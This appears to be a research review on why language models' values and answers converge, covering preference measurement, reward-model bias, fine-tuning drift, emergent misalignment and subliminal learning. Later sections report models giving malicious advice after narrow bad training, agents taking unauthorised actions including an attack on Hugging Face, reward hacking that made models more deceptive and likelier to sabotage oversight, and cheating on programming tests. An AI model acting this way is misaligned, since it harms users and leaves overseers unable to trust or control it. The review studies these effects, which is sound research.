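Noise affects this measure differently. Among human players, the effect of age was 0.49. A model that shared this preference but answered at random half the time would score about 0.25, and its score would move closer to the human figure if it just answered more consistently. Yet a model that always spared the young would score 1, which is further from the human figure than the noisy model's score. The human figure is an average over millions of people who disagree, so a model could match it without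 sharing any one person's values.

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behaviour was in 116 short scenes, on a scale from 0 to 4, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. In one scene about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. Models from the same developer tended to give similar ratings. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average.

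Kirgis writes in his abstract that models differ from one another as well as from people, and that "these differences increase as model capabilities increase". His results are much stronger evidence that models grow less like people than that they grow less like one another. Suppose people rate an act of disloyalty at 2.0 and two small models rate it at 1.9 and 1.5. If their larger successors rate it at 1.1 and 1.0, both have moved away from people, but the gap between them has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. Something like this could have happened, because Kirgis describes the models as moving in a common direction, towards care, fairness and liberty and away from loyalty and authority.

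| Source | Comparison | Trend with size or capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | models with each other, on 500 outcomes | more alike |
| Takemoto | models with Moral Machine players | closer to people |
| Kirgis, results | models with Americans, on 116 scenes | further from people |
| Kirgis, abstract | models with each other as well | further apart |

Only the claim in Kirgis's abstract conflicts with utility convergence. Takemoto and Kirgis found opposite trends, but both could be right, because a model could come closer to people on whether to save five lives or one while moving away from them on whether disloyalty is wrong. The two studies also used different groups of people, and Kirgis tested mostly large commercial models, whereas Takemoto's models ranged upward from very small ones. Kirgis calls his findings preliminary because they rest on few questions and one human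 sample.

### Option order, neutral answers and language

Models sometimes choose "A" whichever outcome it stands for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It took the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Counting "always A" as a 50–50 preference also made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. These results are good evidence that the model had a sensible preference near the point where it seemed indifferent, though in other cases the same pattern could come from a model that hadn't compared the outcomes.

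Models often choose a neutral answer when one is available. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two extra options, one for equal preference and one for "it depends". When asked directly about their preferences, models chose one of these options between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A neutral option can also weaken evidence of a particular preference. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar ranking of countries using a four-point scale with no midpoint, but more uniform scores using a five-point scale that allowed equal valuation.

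Researchers still disagree about how forced choice affects measured values in general. *GYROval* (2026) summarises research in which answers were close to random after correcting for order and labels, research in which cultural patterns grew stronger when models could answer freely, and a study that found forced-choice and free answers fairly consistent.

Changing the language can alter a model's choices too. Mazeika and colleagues found that each of the two OpenAI models they checked had strongly correlated utilities across seven languages. But *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compared six recent models on 18 dilemmas in Korean and English, and the favoured option changed in 2 dilemmas for Claude Opus and 6 for GPT-5.4, with the other four models in between. These results are compatible, because correlations across 500 outcomes can stay high while close choices change. Since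 translation alone can change one model's choices on 6 of 18 dilemmas, a disagreement of that size between two models is weak evidence that their values differ.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages. One set of dilemmas included judgements from speakers of each language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with these speakers was 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models' stated reasoning varied less across languages than their verdicts did. One Qwen model's explanations appealed most often to consequences in every language except Hindi, where they appealed most often to duty. The lower scores in Hindi might come from different values or from poorer command of the language.

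### Stated preferences and choices with consequences

All these measurements record what models say when asked, and a model could give consistent answers that have little effect on what it does. Mazeika and colleagues come closest to testing this with a set of open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities carry over to another kind of question, but a model gives up nothing by naming a painting.

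In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash more realistic choices, taken from 5,728 Reddit posts asking for advice. In one, a woman is deciding whether to move to a city or stay in her small town. Each model had to pick one option, and about 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. However, the choices were about other people's lives, and GPT-4o, one of the models tested, had labelled the value behind each option.

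Researchers have also found consistent preferences in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a paper about the gap between such utilities and behaviour, fitted utilities for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. These utilities predicted held-out choices correctly 94.4% of the time on average, which would not happen if the models chose at random. But consistency doesn't show that a preference matters to a model, just as a person who always picks blue over green when made to choose may still ignore colour when buying a coat.

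### Repeating the comparison in 2026

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), applies the forced-choice method to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and two other models. The researchers ask a model which of two people, companies or countries it trusts more, or which it would rather see gain influence, and turn thousands of answers into a ranking. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, summarises the result by saying that the models rank the world almost identically.

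This suggests that the similarity Mazeika and colleagues found among leading models persists in newer ones. It doesn't replicate their main finding, that similarity rises with capability, because it covers only a handful of models, all highly capable. The models' answers may also reflect shared beliefs as well as shared values. If every model has read that a certain company defrauded its customers, they may all trust it less for that reason.

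Results from the World Values Survey were more mixed. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports on his blog that *The Economist* gave the survey to 25 leading models and placed them on two axes. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were very close together, while DeepSeek R1 was far from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a later model by the same company. That doesn't fit well with Kirgis's clusters by developer. Two axes leave out most of the detail, though, so models that are close on the chart could still disagree on many questions.

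### A river, an oak and serendipity

Models also give similar answers to prompts that have many acceptable answers. This is evidence about their policies rather than their goals, since a model that writes "oak" when asked to name a tree doesn't necessarily value oaks.

Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models form an "Artificial Hivemind". They asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test on 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). The 750 answers were highly concentrated, but mostly on one idea, with 80.5% mentioning a river and 13.6% a weaver. Others mentioned pickpockets, glaciers and candles.

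Schaeffer and colleagues object mainly to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues converted answers into lists of numbers and treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Their baseline was answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found that 20–32% of these pairs passed 0.8. Answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison. The original study collected no human answers, so it is unknown how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt made answers more diverse.

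Parikh compared models by their one-word answers instead of using similarity scores. He put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models up to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When he asked for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 18 of the 20 categories for which he had data on people, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

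Some of the apparent differences between models came from random sampling. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were, given the other models' answers. The most unusual model, Phi-4, scored 5.3 bits, which means that its typical answer had a probability of about 1 in 39 among the other models' answers. When it always gave its most likely answer, its score fell by 2 bits, to about 1 in 10. Most of the other unusual models also moved towards the rest, which suggests that they differed more in how widely they sampled than in their first choice.

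Newer models weren't always more alike. Within the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, later releases gave more conventional answers, but the fifth generation of Claude reversed the trend. After allowing for the models' size class, Parikh found no overall trend with release order.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) reports that agreement between models on which passages to highlight in web articles rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. Models' agreement with human readers rose nearly as fast but stopped at about the level that two readers reach with each other. When asked twice, GPT-4o agreed with itself at 0.101. If this score behaves like a correlation, two models as inconsistent as GPT-4o could not have agreed at 0.178 even with identical judgement, so some of the rise may come from more consistent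 answers.

Nearly every model says "oak", and neither knowledge nor goals can explain why, since no fact makes it the right answer and "willow" would be just as helpful. The models evidently share habits that their tasks don't require. The same kind of habit could explain why two models both choose the parrot over the kayak. Agreement on lower poverty is harder to explain by habit, because the models have a reason to prefer one answer. A test of shared values should give most weight to choices where such a reason exists.

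## What makes the values of two language models alike or different

Assistants from two companies can rank outcomes similarly for several reasons. They may have learned from the same web pages, imitated similar example answers or been rewarded for similar work, and their makers may have written similar rules for them. Researchers can't tell which of these causes matters by comparing only the finished assistants, because the companies differ in all of them at once.

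This invented table shows scores for how strongly a model puts candour before kindness. Two companies each have a *base model*, the network produced by pretraining, and a recipe for post-training. Each company has tried both recipes on its base model.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 70 | 40 |
| Base B | 60 | 30 |

The public can use only two of the four combinations, base A with recipe 1 and base B with recipe 2, and these differ by 40 points. The other two combinations show that the recipe accounts for 30 of those points and the base for 10. Researchers have made some comparisons of this kind, mostly with small open models, by changing one ingredient and keeping the others fixed.

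### Love and freedom

A *reward model* is a network that scores answers, and developers use its scores as rewards when they train an assistant. They usually build one by further training an existing language model on pairs of answers, each marked with the one people preferred. If only these preferences mattered, two reward models trained on the same pairs would have the same values.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that reward models trained on the same preferences can still have different values. In earlier work, they had reward models score every entry in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built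 on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom".

The new study compared ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead. It used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (success, ability, freedom) and *communion* (love, family, friendship). Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

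The same difference appeared in the pretrained models, before anyone had trained them to follow instructions or score answers. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preferences and settings. In a run with about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Roughly 100,000 preferences closed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not the gap between either model and Qwen, a family from Alibaba that leans even further towards communion.

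When training penalises departures from an earlier policy, the result depends on that policy as well as on the rewards, as it did for robots choosing between equally good routes. The base model supplies the earlier policy, and it also shapes the rewards if the developer builds the reward model from it. Suppose one base produces "love" 75% of the time and "freedom" otherwise, while another does the reverse. If both answers receive the same reward, training leaves the rates of "love" at 75% and 25%. But if each reward model gives one extra point to its own base's more frequent answer, and the penalty strength β in the earlier formula is 1, the rates become 89% and 11%. The two assistants would then differ more than their bases did, even though they were trained on the same human preferences.

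Christian and colleagues also compared Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, from 1 to 70 billion weights. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and with one exception the gap grew with size. Under utility convergence, the gap should shrink as models get larger. However, their measure gives more weight to answers that a model is likely to produce, so the gap also grows when models choose the same favourites more often, for example when a model goes from saying "Love" 60% of the time to 95%.

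These comparisons treat the base model as a single factor, although it combines the pretraining text, the network's design and the random seed. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) varied only the seed. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network into a reward model five times, using a different seed each time.

The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when they picked the best of 16 new answers, two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. (They would have disagreed 94% of the time if they had picked at random.) Some of these disagreements may have been between answers with nearly equal scores. However, reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen answers clearly lower than reward models from the same run did, even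 in the largest networks, which had 3 billion weights.

Reward models trained with different seeds still had some faults in common. In one case, every model in a group gave a good score to a long reply that failed to answer the question. Eisenstein and colleagues averaged several reward models to cancel out individual errors. This helped, but it couldn't remove a fault that all the models shared.

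### Where a model gets its opinions

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training or other reinforcement learning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models through these stages. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as stopping immigration, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was in favor, against or neutral.

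Researchers fine-tuned each model on one of two popular collections of examples, neither of which was designed to teach opinions about immigration. WildChat contains real conversations between people and an earlier OpenAI model, and 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples are supportive. After training on WildChat, the smallest Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, it was only 1 point more likely to be neutral but 15 points more likely to be supportive.

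Preference training on standard data changed these opinions less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns a model's values. That seems slightly too strong, because on climate change one of the three training methods raised support by 27 points, compared with 38 points from fine-tuning.

They attribute the small changes to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in tone and length. To test this, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always the preferred one, support for immigration rose by 53 points with a method called DPO, by 15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO, which penalises departures from the earlier model. Weakening the penalty let PPO change opinions more. The training method alone can therefore lead two models with the same base and data to different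 values.

A team at Google DeepMind found that supervised fine-tuning also accounts for much of the behaviour of its Gemini models. The team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the public versions. Both sets scored similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and a programming task where a model could cheat. The team had expected otherwise, and warns that the result may not hold for other companies' models.

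Developers who know which stage of training produces a trait may still not know which examples cause it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often does surprisingly little to remove it from the model. One of the traits was negative emotion, so a developer could delete every gloomy answer from the training data and still get a gloomy model, perhaps because the gloom came from pretraining or from examples that don't look gloomy.

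These results are compatible with the base model having a lasting influence. Fine-tuning can quickly change what a model says about immigration without changing a preference for love over freedom that it inherited from the base model. Bhatia and colleagues studied only post-training, so their results don't show how much of a model's outlook formed earlier.

### From car advice to bank robbery

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it did so in 20% of its answers to 8 selected questions and in 6% of its answers to 48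 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to have mattered more than the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect when they trained models on bad advice about health, law, cars and five other subjects, using three random seeds for each set of examples. Bad advice led to similar levels of misalignment whatever the subject, while good advice led to none. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model that had learned only to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

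Such a model could have fit its training by learning only to give bad advice about cars, or by learning to act like someone who harms people. The second, more general lesson may be easier to learn if pretraining has already taught the model to imitate such a person, because further training then only has to bring out that character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues looked for an exception by varying the learning schedule for a model that learned risky financial advice, but no run learned the advice as well while behaving clearly better elsewhere.

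This is the closest thing researchers have found to a pressure that pushes different models toward the same character. It resembles simplicity bias, since one change of character accounts for thousands of training examples. If it works as described, models that learn bad behaviour from unrelated training data should end up with much the same character.

Several experiments support this. Nadaf compared the directions of activity shared by separately fine-tuned models and found a similarity of 0.90, while chance would give about 0.11. He also found a related pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any bad training. He had the model read identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful, and measured the difference in its activity. Adding that difference to the untouched model's activity made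 up to 45% of its answers misaligned.

Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. But it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn a narrow bad habit and still behave well otherwise. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between flawed code and the same code in a security course. In his model, the security course version produced at least as many misaligned answers.

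Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of a network that cause narrow harmful training to produce misaligned answers on other subjects. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. On questions about other subjects, the three versions gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. They ranked 368 attention heads, components that pass information between words, by how much each moved the model's activity towards misalignment. The same three heads were in the top five for all three versions.

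When Haseeb and Tahir restored the original outputs of the top five heads, misaligned answers to nine test questions fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance version, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medicine version. So the versions rely partly on the same components, but other components must matter too. All the versions also started with the same weights, so it is less surprising that training changed them in similar ways.

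Models with different bases show some of the same changes. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models and found that bad training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. They then searched a million web documents for text related to the features that caused misalignment, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Similar stories in the pretraining text could explain why different models can take on similar bad characters. Confirming this would require pretraining a model without the stories and then training it on the same bad advice.

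### Good character spreads too

Training on good behaviour in one area can also improve behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, another OpenAI paper, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues gave two models the same amount of reinforcement learning, but for one they replaced 5% of the usual data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. That model did better than the other on 44 of 53 separate tests, and by about 9 percentage points on average across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines remained statistically significant.

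In another run, the extra conversations were all about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. As with the model trained on bad car advice that then brought up bank robbery, training on one subject changed behavior on others, but here the behavior improved.

Changes in character can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and removed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. A general character is easier to learn than a narrow habit, and this seems to be true of both good and bad characters. If two companies' models converged on a good character, it would be mostly because of the examples and rewards the companies chose.

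The word "character" may also suggest more unity than these models have. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of good behaviour. If good behaviour had a single source, a model that did well on one test would usually do well on the others. But the average correlation between tests was only about 0.1, and the strongest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. Good behaviours therefore go together slightly, but knowing that a model is unusually honest barely helps predict whether it will cheat on a programming task.

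### Cats in the numbers

Many companies train their models partly on text that other models wrote, which could make the models' values more alike. In the simplest case, the values are visible in the text. For example, the neutral answers in the WildChat dataset came from a model that tended to be neutral, and models that imitated those answers became more neutral.

One model can also pick up another's preferences through *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers alone, and the student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal.

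One hypothesis is that some words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. A student model that learns to produce those numbers would then express a stronger preference for cats. If this is right, the trait should pass most easily between models that began with the same weights, because a differently trained network would have different entanglements. Subliminal learning could then make related models more alike but have little effect between models from competing companies.

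The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied it in open models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A preference for cats transferred best with a small addition, and a preference for eagles with a larger one. When the researchers trained all of the weights, the effect disappeared. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. A Qwen student whose teacher preferred wolves mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in up to 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in about 13% when it received none.

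On this evidence, subliminal learning is unlikely to explain much of the agreement between leading models. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether their explanation holds for those models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Unexpectedly, the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers affected the result much more than the seed used to train the student. Two students can therefore end up with different preferences because their teacher happened to write different numbers, even if no reader could tell the two sets of numbers apart.

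### Agents that exceed their instructions

In 2026, models from several developers took unauthorised actions in tests, at different rates. In one case, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. If agents from competing companies ignore restrictions in similar ways, the cause might be similar reinforcement learning. A grader that checks only whether a task is finished gives an agent the same reward whether or not it ignored a restriction. If every company's graders had this weakness, all their agents would learn to ignore restrictions, and the rates could differ because some graders detect violations more often.

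Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that a model that learned to exploit faulty rewards on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not malicious in general. Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced cheating by changing 5% of the reinforcement learning data. What developers reward therefore affects how much their agents cheat and deceive.

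In the Gemini comparison, by contrast, models with only supervised fine-tuning cheated about as often as the finished ones, so the last round of reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the source of their cheating. An earlier round might be, because the fine-tuning examples include recorded attempts by models. If those models had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, a new model could learn to cheat by imitating them.

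Agents could also act alike without shared training, because wider access to computers and information helps with many final goals. Similar behaviour in these tests is therefore weak evidence of similar goals.

### Predicting the next training run

Earlier runs are most useful for predicting a new one when both start from the same base model. If someone fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on bad legal advice, the results for medicine, finance and sports suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of its answers to similar questions would be misaligned and some of the same attention heads would be involved.

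Predicting individual answers is harder. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activity before fine-tuning to predict how harmful its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation. The rest depended partly on the training data, since fine-tuning the same model on different examples changed how harmful its answers to the same questions were.

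Predictions about a model's values are less reliable when the base model changes. The number of preferences that was enough to make Llama and Gemma converge wasn't enough for Qwen. Subliminal learning worked in Qwen and Gemma, but Nief and colleagues couldn't find it in Llama 3.1. A developer who switches to a new base model therefore can't assume that the same training will produce the same values.

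Changing the pretraining seed should barely affect a model's average performance, but it may change the model's choices in situations that training didn't cover. The best evidence for this comes from reward models that are tiny by current standards. None of these studies pretrained a leading model twice to compare its values, which would be very expensive. We therefore don't know whether a leading assistant would have the same preferences if it were pretrained with a different seed.

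These studies also don't isolate the effect of a developer's specification, the document that describes how its models should behave, because none of them changed only that document. A specification can affect a model only if the model reads it or if people use it to produce examples, grades or instructions. Two companies with different specifications could still end up with nearly the same training data.

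| Change only | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| the pretraining text | whether stories about villains supply the bad character that narrow training brings out |
| the pretraining seed of a large assistant | whether a second run would rank outcomes in the same way |
| the written specification | whether the document affects values when the method for producing training data stays the same |
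| the rewards for agents' tasks | whether agents overstep because graders ignore it |

The most direct test of why leading assistants agree would be for two companies to swap post-training recipes, as in the example of candour and kindness. If assistants trained with the same recipe had similar values regardless of their base model, either company could change its assistant's values by changing its post-training. If the values depended on the base model instead, the company might have to change its pretraining.
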